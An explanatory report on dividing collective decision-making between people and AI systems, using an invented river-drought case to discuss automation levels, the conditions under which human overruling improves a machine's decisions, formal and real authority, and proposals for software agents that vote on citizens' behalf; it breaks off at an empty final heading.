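# Solving collective problems with AI: collaboration or delegation, and what each does to human agency and oversight

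## Collective problems and the ways people and machines can share them

A collective problem is one whose solution needs knowledge, agreement or action from many people. Examples include finding a treatment for a disease and keeping a fishery from collapse. People have long used tools on such problems, from census tables to weather models. AI systems can now also do work that used to fall to committees and negotiators, such as drafting proposals and bargaining over them. That raises the question of how to divide the work between people and machines.

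In collaboration, people and an AI system both shape the result during the work. In delegation, people give a machine a task to do or a decision to make for them, and they may or may not check the result. Outsourcing is delegation in which people no longer do the work, decide anything in it or routinely check it. The extremes are fairly easy to tell apart, but the borders are blurry. For example, an official who glances at a program's output once a month has nearly outsourced the work.

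### Three reasons a group gets stuck

Sometimes nobody in a group knows the answer. Sometimes the members know a lot but disagree about the aim. Sometimes they agree on the aim and know how to reach it, but each gains by leaving the effort to the others, which economists call free-riding.

In an invented case, three towns that draw water from one river and its reservoir face a drought. They have three different problems to solve. They have to forecast how much water the river will bring by the end of summer, decide whose use comes first, and get every town to cut back.

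Forecasting the river's flow in August is a problem of knowledge. The flow depends on the snow left in the hills, on groundwater and on how much the farms upstream are pumping, and no single person knows all of that. But the forecast has a right answer that everyone will have seen by September, so the towns can check how accurate any forecaster was, human or machine.

No such test exists for the order of priority, because nothing that happens in September will prove that orchards should have come before fish. Voting doesn't always settle it either. Suppose the upper town ranks households first, then farms, then fish. The middle town, where most homes have their own wells, ranks farms first, then fish, then households. The lower town lives off its fishery and ranks fish first, then households, then farms. Two of the three towns prefer households to farms, two prefer farms to fish, and two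 prefer fish to households, so the majority preferences form a cycle with no winner. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. No program, however capable, can find the towns' common will in these rankings, because they don't contain one. Somebody has to choose a rule for breaking the cycle, and that choice partly determines which priority wins.

Even if the towns agree on everything, a town can still lose by cutting its water use. If a town loses 2 (in crops, for example) for each unit it cuts, and each unit left in the reservoir is worth 1 to each of the three towns because it keeps all their pumps running, then one cut produces a total benefit of 3. The group gains 1 overall, but the town that makes the cut loses 2 and gets only 1 back.

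| What the towns do | Result for a town that cuts | Result for a town that does not |
|---|---|---|
| All three cut | +1 | – |
| Two cut, one does not | 0 | +2 |
| One cuts, two do not | −1 | +1 |
| Nobody cuts | – | 0 |

Whatever the other two do, a town comes out 1 ahead by not cutting, but if none of them cut, each gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get if they all did. It helps to tie each town's cut to the others' cuts, such as through meters that everyone can read, or fines. Better information about the payoffs doesn't help, because a town can know this table and still keep pumping.

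In real droughts, the three are hard to separate. A town that doesn't want to cut its water use will tend to find fault with the forecast, so the group seems to need a better model when it needs a better agreement. This is an easy mistake to make with AI because the group can buy a better forecasting model.

### Sharing the river with a machine

In a collaborative arrangement, the towns' hydrologists might work through the model's forecast with the program. They notice that one gauge looks odd, add two wells to the model that a farmer drilled in spring, and run it again, and the program flags one of their figures that doesn't fit the snow record. In the outsourced version, the program reads the sensors and publishes a number each morning, and the towns plan around it. The outsourced forecast may well be more accurate, but after some years there may be nobody left in the towns who could tell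 that a number looks wrong.

To set priorities, the councillors could have a program draft several possible orders, work out who would lose what under each, and look for wording that all three towns might accept. The councillors would still argue, amend and vote themselves. Or they could give the program a general instruction, such as "minimise economic loss", and let it rank the uses. Choosing that instruction already settles most of the dispute, because fish bring in less money than orchards and so will come last. The lower town may not find this out until its stretch of river runs dry.

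Outsourcing looks most attractive for the cutback. In a collaboration, a program would monitor the meters and propose a schedule, which the towns' negotiators would then adjust and sign. A town could go further and use an artificial delegate, a program that deals with the other towns on its behalf under instructions set beforehand. With full delegation, one program would run all the pumps. This would end free-riding, because no town could pump more than its share, but the towns would also lose the ability to choose how much they pump. Whether that is a good trade depends a great deal on who set the shares.

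The towns can choose a different arrangement for each step. They could outsource the forecast, debate the priorities among themselves and send delegates to negotiate the cutback.

### From a list to a scale

Long before programs could draft agreements, engineers were asking which tasks to give to people and which to machines. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of air navigation and traffic control, in which he and nine co-authors listed eleven things that either people or machines do better. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information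 briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively, and doing many different things at once.

Many readers concluded from this list that each job should go to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. Fitts and his colleagues were more careful. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build, and they mentioned cost, training and maintaining skills as other considerations. Later machines have borne out the warning and made parts of the list outdated. They overtook people at long-term storage fairly soon, and have since done so at much of pattern perception.

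Critics also saw a problem with the comparison itself. Once an engineer can describe a person's job exactly enough to compare it with a machine's, the engineer is close to building a machine that does it, so people are left with whatever nobody has yet managed to describe. Despite these criticisms, De Winter and Dodou (2011) noted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that researchers were still citing the list sixty years later. It remains a sensible place to start for a task like forecasting the river, because the towns can measure who forecasts better. It is no use for setting the order of priority, because the towns disagree about what counts as better.

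*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) describes a closer kind of partnership. In 1957, J. C. R. Licklider, another American psychologist, had tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours putting six sets of results on how well people understand speech through noise into comparable form, because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed that he had been choosing what to work on largely by how much clerical labour it would take. He studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but plenty of researchers would probably recognise his experience.

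Licklider proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers do the routine work between decisions. People would also handle the very rare situations for which the computer had no procedure. This divides the work by strengths, much as Fitts's report did. But Licklider also wanted the computer to help while a person was still working out what the problem was, and to turn up flaws in the reasoning along the way. He distinguished this from systems that engineers had meant to automate fully, where the remaining staff mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate. Staff in that position work alongside a machine without really collaborating with it.

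He didn't expect the partnership to last forever. He was willing to concede that machines would one day dominate thinking. He guessed that there would be 15 years of symbiosis before machines could do much on their own, though he said it might be 10 or 500. He also qualified his claim that people would set the goals with the words "at least in the early years".

By the 1970s engineers had machines that could act alone for short stretches, and they began to ask how closely a person should supervise them. One robot arm from that period, built at MIT for research on undersea work, could take a nut off a bolt. The arm turned the nut, pulled, and checked the resistance. If the resistance was above a limit the operator had set, the nut was still on, and the arm repeated the cycle. Once the resistance fell below the limit, the operator got control back. Engineers in this field distinguished sharing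 control, where the person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where the person hands over the task completely for a while. In this report, collaboration is close to sharing control, and delegation is close to trading it.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and became famous for a scale of ten levels of automation, which later writers reworded somewhat. For the keeper of a river sluice gate, the scale goes roughly like this. At level 1 the keeper gets no help. At level 2 the computer lists all possible settings, at 3 it narrows them to a few, and at 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it moves the gate if the keeper approves. At 6 the keeper has a limited time to veto the move. At 7 the computer moves the gate and then reports what it did, at 8 it reports only if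 the keeper asks, and at 9 only if its program calls for a report. At level 10 it runs the gate and ignores the keeper.

Somewhere past the middle of the range from collaboration to full delegation, the human overseer's work becomes a different job. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which automation had left operators with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

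A single number is a crude description of a whole system, and Sheridan himself helped to develop a more detailed one. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The three towns might automate the reading of gauges almost fully, automate most of the analysis, leave the decision about who cuts to the councils, and let a computer move the gates to match. A single label such as "level 6" or "level 4" would hide these differences. The paper also points out that automation changes what people do and doesn't merely replace it. A keeper who no longer reads gauges has to judge whether to believe the sensors, which is a different and maybe harder skill.

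### Execution, involvement and leadership

The four stages can still mislead a reader who assumes that whatever the machine gains, the person gives up. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that a high degree of automation can coexist with a high degree of human control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of US adults to distinguish several things that a single scale combines. Execution is how much of the task the AI performs. Involvement, which the paper calls "collaboration", is how much the person takes part. Leadership is how much the AI directs the activity. The paper adds authority, meaning whether important actions remain subject to a person's approval, review or override, and points out that these need not change together.

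The share of the work that machines do can be a misleading measure of human control. Suppose a program produces forty complete water plans overnight, each with its costs worked out, and councillors spend a week arguing over them. The AI does much of the work, but the councillors are also heavily involved and direct the whole process. Now suppose a program sends crews out to turn valves by hand, telling each crew which valve to turn and how far. People do all the physical work, but the AI directs it. Judged by the machines' share of the work, the second arrangement would seem more human, even though it gives people less control over the water.

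The combination that most people find hardest to picture is a machine that does nearly everything while people still decide. Research offers a working example. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, analysed AI systems for science by asking three questions about each: what activities the inquiry needs, which actor performs them, and who has the authority to turn a proposal into a consequential action. One of their cases is AutoResearchClaw, a system in which AI agents carry out a research project stage by stage. The agents can move from one stage to the next by themselves, but at designated checkpoints a human researcher controls whether the work goes on. By hours of labour the AI's share must be close to the whole. The power to stop the project or let it continue is still the researcher's. (The three authors worked from published descriptions of these systems,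 so their account covers how the arrangement is supposed to run, and researchers in a hurry may use it differently.)

People can also divide authority more finely. Four different parties could hold the powers to propose a hypothesis, choose it for further study, approve the experiment and halt it. An AI agent acting as a critic may spot a serious error but have no power to stop the work. On the river, the engineer might be allowed to close a gate in an emergency but not to reopen it.

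Zheng and colleagues warn that whoever controls which options are considered can shape a decision without having any formal say in it. If the program in the river case shows the councillors three plans out of a possible thousand, and all three spare the orchards, the councillors have little left to decide. Zheng and colleagues argue that human approval is meaningful only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it to someone else.

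### Agency and oversight

Human agency is people's ability to set aims, make choices that affect the outcome, and revise them later. Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it.

The common vocabulary for oversight comes partly from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by how much people take part in their actions. A robot with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A robot with a human on the loop can do both while an operator supervises and can override it. A robot with a human out of the loop can do both without any human input or interaction. The same terms apply to other machines. A sluice gate that waits for the keeper's approval has a human in the loop (level 5 on the ten-level scale), while one that moves unless the keeper objects has a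 human on the loop (level 6).

These labels describe a person's formal role, which may give them little real control. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if supervision was so limited that the human might as well have been absent. A keeper with ten seconds to veto each of four hundred gate movements a night is on the loop in name only. The labels also leave out agency almost entirely, because they cover who may approve or block an action but not who chose its aim.

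That omission matters because people can lose agency and keep oversight. Imagine that the towns sign a thirty-year contract under which a program shares out the water to minimize lost farm income. Inspectors read the program's logs, check every gate movement against the contract, and halt and repair the program whenever it deviates. This is excellent oversight. But the lower town has come to regret leaving the fish out of the contract, and the inspectors can only return the program to a rule that nobody may change. Halting the program does affect the outcome, so some agency must survive wherever oversight does, but it is limited because it lets people refuse an outcome without letting them choose another.

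People can also keep their agency but lose oversight. Suppose the councils vote every spring on the order of priority, and a program applies the result. A town that changes its mind can argue its case and win the next vote, so people still set the aim and revise it. But suppose also that only the program reads the meters, and that it publishes only a total for the whole river. If it misreads one meter and leaves the middle town a tenth short all summer, nobody can find the error or correct it. It is doubtful how long the councils can keep their agency without oversight, because when they vote again next spring, their only figures on how the last plan worked will come from a program they cannot check.

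## Formal models of when a person improves a machine's decision

A person who can overrule a program may make its decisions worse. Suppose a program forecasts whether the water at each of many pumping stations along a river will be deep enough to pump next week. A hydrologist reviews every forecast and may reverse it. The answer for each station is yes or no, and it is known a week later. Whether she helps depends on how accurate she and the program each are, and on how well she picks the forecasts to reverse.

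### The overruling condition

Let a be the probability that the program is right, and h the probability that the hydrologist would be right on her own. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the forecasts the program gets wrong are no harder for her than the rest. When she agrees with a forecast, she leaves it unchanged.

In a share h(1 − a) of cases, the program is wrong and she would be right. She overrules it in a fraction r of these cases, and each time she rescues a forecast. In a share a(1 − h), the program is right and she would be wrong. She overrules it in a fraction e of these, and each time she spoils a good forecast. Their joint accuracy is therefore

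a − a(1 − h)e + h(1 − a)r

She improves on the program only if she rescues more forecasts than she spoils, which means that

r/e > [a/(1 − a)] ÷ [h/(1 − h)]

The right-hand side is the program's odds of being right divided by hers. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time and she is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds are nine to one and four to one, so r has to be more than 2.25 times e. In 1,000 forecasts the program makes 100 mistakes, and she would get 80 of those right. It gets the other 900 right, and she would get 180 of those wrong. If she overrules it on 60 per cent of the 80 and 20 per cent of the 180, she corrects 48 forecasts and makes 36 wrong, so the number of correct forecasts rises from 900 to 912.

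Now the towns buy a program that is right 98 per cent of the time, while the hydrologist's skill and habits stay the same. Out of 1,000 forecasts, the program gets 20 wrong, of which she would get 16 right, and 980 right, of which she would get 196 wrong. The ratio she needs rises to 196/16, or 12.25. She rescues about 10 forecasts and spoils about 39, so the number of correct forecasts falls from 980 to about 950. Even if she rescued all 16, she could spoil no more than 15 and still improve on the program's total.

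Put more simply, if the AI is the more accurate of the two and the person never changes an answer on which both agree, the pair beats the AI exactly when more than half of the person's overrulings are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved this without assuming independence in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because when the hydrologist disagrees with the 90 per cent program, the program is wrong only 31 per cent of the time, and when she disagrees with the 98 per cent program, it is wrong less than 8 per cent of the time.

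Urging people to be more sceptical may therefore not help, because a generally sceptical person overrules both good and bad answers more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overruled correct AI advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7 per cent. The experiment's four conditions changed how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect.

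To measure r and e, researchers can ask people for an answer, show them the AI's answer, and then ask for a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls it "correct self-reliance" when people keep a right answer despite wrong advice, and "incorrect self-reliance" when they keep a wrong answer despite right advice. Campagner and colleagues collected seven clinical datasets of this kind. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

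| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Together | r/e needed to beat the AI | r/e reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 77% | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 70% | 59% | 66% | 2.08 | 1.45 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 83% | 73% | 78% | 2.11 | 1.34 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 81% | 78% | 80% | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 84% | 0.82 | 1.17 |
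| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 73% | 77% | 80% | 0.72 | 2.74 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | 0.94 | 4.70 |

The pair beat both of its members only in the last three rows, where the clinicians were already more accurate than the AI. There the bar for beating the AI is below 1, but for the pair to beat the clinicians too, the clinicians must give way often enough when the AI is right. They did so in all seven data sets. The condition helps to explain a pattern in a meta-analysis reanalysed in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026). Combinations tended to gain where people alone were better than the AI and lose where the AI was better.

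Campagner and colleagues blame the four failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts don't fit this explanation very well. In those four data sets, clinicians who started with the right answer kept it against a wrong AI 85 to 91 per cent of the time, and those who started with a wrong answer kept it against a right AI 59 to 84 per cent of the time. This looks more like stubbornness than deference, and having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may have encouraged it. The AI was also simulated in all four failures, so clinicians using a real system for months might learn to behave differently.

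### Shared errors, private information and the cost of checking

Assuming that their errors are independent may overstate how much the hydrologist can help. She and the program may both rely on the same snow survey, and if the survey is wrong, both will be wrong. With the 90 per cent program, independent errors would coincide in 20 forecasts out of 1,000. If they coincide in 60 instead, she can catch at most 40 of the program's mistakes and could spoil 140 good forecasts, so the ratio she needs rises from 2.25 to 3.5. If 90 errors coincide, it rises to 11. If all 100 do, she can't help at all, even though she is still right 80 per cent of the time.

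The heart traces show this effect in real data. If their errors had been independent, the clinicians and the AI would both have been wrong in about 12 per cent of readings, given how accurate each was, but they were both wrong in 20 per cent. That raised the ratio the clinicians needed from 1.60 to 2.08. Their actual ratio was slightly below even 1.60.

A person can improve a program's decisions when she knows something it doesn't. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Similarly, suppose the hydrologist hears from a farmer that a gate upstream has jammed. If she has decisive news like this in 5 forecasts out of 1,000, all of which the program got wrong, and she overrules it only then, she raises even the 98 per cent program's accuracy to 98.5 per cent. Her general accuracy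 hardly matters, because she leaves the other forecasts to the program. The danger is that people overrule a program because they wrongly believe they have decisive information.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that going with whichever of a person and a program is more confident can give worse decisions than relying on either alone. They assumed that every forecaster is calibrated, meaning that when a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance, the event happens 70 per cent of the time. Even then, any fixed rule that turns the forecasters' probabilities into a yes or a no will in some situations do worse than the least accurate forecaster, unless the rule follows the same forecaster essentially always.

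In an invented example covering 20 weeks, the hydrologist and the program each give either an 80 per cent or a 30 per cent chance that the river will be too low.

| Hydrologist | Program | Weeks | River too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 8 | 8 |
| 80% | 30% | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 80% | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 8 | 3 |

Both are calibrated. Each gave an 80 per cent chance of low water for ten of the 20 weeks, and the river was too low in eight of those. Each gave a 30 per cent chance for the other ten, and the river was too low in three. Either one alone would have been right in 15 weeks. But in the four weeks when they disagreed, the more confident one was always wrong, so following it gives the right answer in only 13 weeks. Averaging does no better, because the average of 80 and 30 is 55, which still makes low water the more likely outcome.

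Peng and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this problem. One is to overrule only when completely certain, as with the jammed gate, because if the certainty is justified, nothing the other forecaster knows can change it. The other is to keep a record of what both forecasters said and what then happened. The towns' record would show that when the forecasters disagree, there is enough water, and a rule based on this would have been right in 17 weeks.

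Checking also takes time. With the 90 per cent program, the hydrologist gains 12 correct forecasts per 1,000 reviews, so reviewing everything is worthwhile only if a wrong forecast costs more than about 83 times as much as a review. Sending her only the doubtful forecasts reduces the number of reviews and lowers the ratio she needs, because the program is less likely to be right on those. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received only the 122 items on which the AI had low confidence, and the AI was right on 46 of them. On such a set, somebody who is right half the time needs a ratio of only 0.61. The weakness is that nobody reviews the program's confident mistakes.

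### Four ways to divide a decision

So far the person and the program have answered the same question, one after the other. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Should Humans Collaborate With AI?*, Phanish Puranam, who studies how organisations divide up work, distinguishes four arrangements. The person and the AI either specialise in different parts of a task or do the same part, and they work either in sequence or in parallel.

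In a second opinion on a diagnosis, the person and the machine do the same work in sequence, and the overruling condition applies directly. They can also do the same work in parallel. Puranam's example is an investment firm that pools separate estimates of a company's profitability. If an analyst predicts a profit of 12 million, a program predicts 8 million and the actual profit is 10.5 million, their average of 10 million is closer than either prediction. If both predictions are too high, the average is too high as well, so this arrangement depends heavily on the analyst and the program making different errors.

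When specialised work is done in parallel, the program might rank companies by their accounts while a partner in the firm interviews the managers. Neither overrules the other, and the hard part for the firm is deciding how much weight to give each. When specialised work is done in sequence, a program might cut 1,000 job applications to 50 and leave the interviews to a manager. The manager makes the final choice among those 50 but can't choose a good applicant from the other 950. An organisation that checks only the final choices will never find out that the program rejected a good applicant.

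Puranam adds that the arrangement with the best results in theory may fail if staff distrust it, so a firm may do better with one they will accept.

### Formal and real authority

The hydrologist's r and e have been fixed so far. But in an organisation, how carefully people examine a decision depends on whether they expect their findings to affect it.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled how a human boss and a human subordinate choose a project. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. The projects look identical until somebody investigates, and for each person at least one would be very bad. Their favourites may differ, but each benefits somewhat from the other's. The boss picks her own favourite if she has learned what the projects are worth. If she has learned nothing, she does best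 to approve whatever the subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly could leave her with a much worse project.

Suppose the boss is informed 30 per cent of the time and the subordinate 80 per cent. She really decides in 30 per cent of cases, and his proposal goes through in 56 per cent (80 per cent of the remaining 70). If her workload grows until she is informed only 10 per cent of the time, his share rises to 72 per cent, even though her formal powers haven't changed. Aghion and Tirole list other things that shift real authority to subordinates, including urgent decisions and the need for several bosses to agree before anyone can intervene.

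A program fits easily into the subordinate's role in this model. The program nearly always has a proposal ready, and the official who must approve it often has no time to study the alternatives. In the model, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to knowing less than the proposer, so telling officials to take their responsibility seriously will have little effect unless they also get the time and means to inform themselves.

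The boss's knowledge has a cost too. If she is well informed she will often override the subordinate, and then he has less reason to investigate. Say that she is informed 60 per cent of the time, that his favourite project is worth 10 to him and that hers is worth 5 to him. While she has the final say, finding his favourite pays off only when she is uninformed, so it is worth 4 to him on average. If the decision is his, finding it is worth 7, because he always gets his 10 and gives up only the chance of her suggestion, which is worth 3 on average. By handing over formal authority the boss gets more initiative from him and loses control. (Closer supervision doesn't always discourage effort. Where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement, Aghion and Tirole accept that it makes people behave better.)

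They also describe a compromise, "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can reverse the action at some cost. The boss then steps in only when the action's harm exceeds the cost of reversing it. A human on the loop is in much the same position, so making a program's actions easier to undo increases that person's real authority.

### How a better AI can weaken a person's effort

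Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled an organisation that must give a decision either to an AI or to an employee. In their model, the AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants. But the organisation may also need the employee to work at learning what the options are worth, and an employee whose findings rarely count will try less hard, a risk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compared to falling asleep at the wheel.

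This example uses invented numbers and a simpler set-up than theirs. A water company needs a repair plan each month. A program finds the best plan for the company in some months and finds none in the others. An engineer can also investigate, which lowers her payoff by 1.4, and she finds her favourite plan 70 per cent of the time. That plan is worth 10 to her and is worth 90 per cent as much to the company as the best plan. The program's plan is worth 5 to her.

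If the program decides whenever it has a plan, her work matters only in the months when it has none. When the program finds a plan 75 per cent of the time, investigating brings her 0.25 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.75 on average, more than the 1.4 she gives up to do it, so she investigates. When the program improves to 85 per cent, investigating brings her only 1.05, and she stops. If she makes the decision instead, her findings always count, so investigating brings her about 4 even with the better program, and she keeps doing it.

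The table shows what the company gets, as a percentage of the value of always having the best plan.

| Program succeeds | Program decides | Engineer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 90.8 (she investigates) | 85.5 (she investigates) |
| 85% of the time | 85.0 (she has stopped) | 88.5 (she investigates) |
| 95% of the time | 95.0 (she has stopped) | 91.5 (she investigates) |

The company should let the weakest program decide and have the engineer fill the gaps. With the middle program, it should let her decide, and with the best one, it can do without her effort. Even if the company always picks the better arrangement, it gets less with the 85 per cent program (88.5) than with the 75 per cent one (90.8), so it might reasonably turn down the upgrade. Athey and colleagues similarly found that an organisation that wants the employee's effort is more likely to leave the decision with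 the employee, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased.

In this example, the company should leave the decision with the engineer if handing it over would end her investigations and if her informed choice is worth more to the company (90) than what the program achieves alone (85). If she would keep investigating anyway, there is no case for giving her the decision.

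Paying a person to investigate carefully is difficult if nobody can see how carefully she looked. Suppose the towns' hydrologist gets a bonus for every forecast that turns out right, and a careful check costs her 1 and catches 80 per cent of the program's mistakes without introducing new ones. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, the bonus has to exceed 12.5 for checking to be worth her while. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, the bonus has to exceed 62.5, and the towns pay it for nearly every forecast, although most would have been right without her.

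Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the paradox can lead sensible managers to hold back a better AI, to rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or to prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Checking takes less effort if the AI has predictable weak spots, because people then know where to look. Employers could also plant known errors and reward people for finding them, as airports do with images of fake weapons on X-ray screens. The reward then no longer depends on how rarely the machine fails, though the planted errors have to resemble the real ones.

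### When there is no right answer

The overruling condition applies only when there is a correct answer, because *a* and *h* have no meaning without one. The models of authority rest on a slightly weaker assumption. Aghion and Tirole, like Athey and colleagues, let the boss and the subordinate want different things, but both papers judge the arrangement by its value to one principal, whose aims are taken as given.

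In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb separate prediction from judgment, the effort of working out what each outcome would be worth. Judgment is part of what the three towns have to do, since a town may not know how much it would mind losing its orchards until it has thought about it. But the towns could all finish that thinking and still disagree about the order of priority. No later event can prove such an order right or wrong, so there is no r or e to measure.

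Condorcet described voting cycles and presented his jury theorem in the same 1785 work. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more accurate than any one of them. This supports pooling forecasts, but greater accuracy does not resolve voting cycles.

Peng and colleagues draw a similar contrast between their theorem and one that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow showed that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it always follows one person. Both theorems leave few fair alternatives to following one person. The towns can get around the forecasting theorem by keeping records of past seasons, but such records would not help them get around Arrow's.

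## Arguments for and against handing collective decisions to machines

If the three towns can't determine from records of past seasons whose water should come first, somebody still has to choose. So far the councils have done it, slowly and with heated argument, and there are reasonable grounds for letting a machine do it instead.

### The case for delegation

A council that meets once a month can't respond to a reservoir that drops by a tenth in a week, but a program can recalculate every town's share each hour. A program can also read all 3,000 letters that residents send about a draft plan, while a conscientious councillor might read fifty.

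Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) list more reasons in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and their list carries some weight because they fear the result of handing decisions to machines. Machines don't tire, and copying one takes only computing power, while training a human expert takes years. A government using machines could put a new rule into effect almost at once and apply it more evenly than its officials would. Machines also don't take bribes or build up a power base, as long as people control them successfully. CCCB Lab's *Augmented Democracy*, an interview with the MIT Media Lab researchers César Hidalgo and Luis Pastor, opens with similar hopes of less corruption and better public investment.

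A program's freedom from local interests is an advantage in decisions about the river, because the councillor who speaks for the farms may own an orchard. But somebody chose the program's instruction and the data it learned from, and the councillor may have influenced those choices, when fewer people were watching.

AI agents are also less certain than older software to treat like cases alike. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) pointed out that an agent with 70 per cent accuracy might get the same 70 per cent of tasks right every time, or might fail on any task three times in ten. An office could give a predictable agent the tasks it handles well and keep the rest, but an agent that fails at random is little use without supervision. The benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined didn't distinguish between the two kinds. O'Reilly,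 the technology publisher, warned in a commentary on AI's volume and speed that scale is a risk as well as an advantage. A thousand councils that use the same program will all make the same mistake, whereas a bad rule made by a single council harms only one valley.

Letting a less accurate human overrule a machine can also harm people. With the hydrologist overruling the program that was 98 per cent accurate, the towns got about 30 fewer correct forecasts in every thousand. If each wrong forecast leaves a pumping station dry, her right to overrule the program leaves about 30 more stations dry, and the people who depend on them never agreed to that. Anyone who defends human judgment on principle has to take this harm into account.

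This argument applies only to questions with a right answer, so it supports delegating the forecast but not the order of priority. It also lets people keep control of the aims. Many parliaments have given an independent central bank the power to set interest rates, because politicians are tempted to cut rates before elections, but parliament can still change the law that gave the bank its power. The towns could give a program a narrow goal on similar terms.

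### Software that votes for citizens

Hidalgo's proposal, which he calls augmented democracy, is bolder because it would let machines express what citizens want. Each citizen would have a software agent, or "digital twin", that predicts how she would vote on each bill before parliament.

In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo starts from the public's limited attention. Technology already lets people vote directly on many questions, but few do. A scheme in Madrid let residents vote on 30 million euros of public investment in a single round, and in a city of millions only a few proposals got more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean website that asked the public about senate bills for more than a decade drew only a few thousand votes per bill. *Digital Twins and Democracy* (2023), a critical study of augmented democracy, also links the idea to citizens' disaffection from lawmaking.

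The agent would learn from questionnaires, from the citizen's corrections, and, if she agreed, from what she reads and buys. She would pick the prediction program from an open market, and she could switch programs or withdraw her data at any time. The agents' combined votes would show how much support a bill would get if the users voted themselves. Hidalgo describes the system as a dial. At one end, every agent would copy the votes of the local member of congress, and the result would be the democracy people have now. From there, a country could hand the agents anything from one decision in a million to most decisions.

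Whoever ran such a system could hold data on the political views of a whole nation. Hidalgo would therefore build it like email, which many organisations run under common rules, and let citizens keep their data wherever they choose. He concedes that decentralised systems are harder to update. They also don't stop most citizens from picking the same program, which would give its maker influence over millions of votes.

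A small bias in that program could reverse a result. In a hypothetical vote, 52 per cent of citizens favour a bill and 48 per cent oppose it. The program predicts about 90 per cent of votes correctly, but it misclassifies 12 per cent of supporters and only 8 per cent of opponents. It therefore counts 49.6 per cent of citizens in favour, 45.8 per cent correctly and 3.8 per cent by mistake, and the bill fails. A larger electorate wouldn't help, because errors that favour the same side don't cancel out.

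In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo tested how well language models could predict people's preferences among policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. After further training on some of these preferences, the models predicted the others more accurately than a rule that assumes people always favour their own side's proposals. This is an advantage because parties combine policies that many voters would rather separate, but a program that would cast somebody's vote should have to meet a higher standard than beating this rule.

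Even if prediction improved, an agent that learns from what people buy and read would learn how they behave, and people sometimes vote against their own behaviour. A man who drives to work every day may vote for a bus lane because he would like to stop driving. People also change their minds while they argue, and a prediction made before the argument will miss the change. Hidalgo replies that the agents' votes could start debates, and that a bill with 30 per cent in favour, 25 per cent against and 45 per cent abstaining would go back for rewriting. Somebody would still have to rewrite it, and in the river example even perfectly accurate agents would only reproduce the cycle between households, farms and fish.

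Hidalgo proposes only unofficial, non-binding trials in which citizens would compare their agent's guess with their own view and correct it, which is closer to collaboration than to delegation. He judged that neither people nor technology were ready, citing the disappointing voice assistants in his own home. Language models have since removed much of the technical obstacle, and experimenters have let simpler artificial delegates play games for people. But it is just as unclear as before who is responsible when an agent casts a vote wrongly.

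### Who pays for checking

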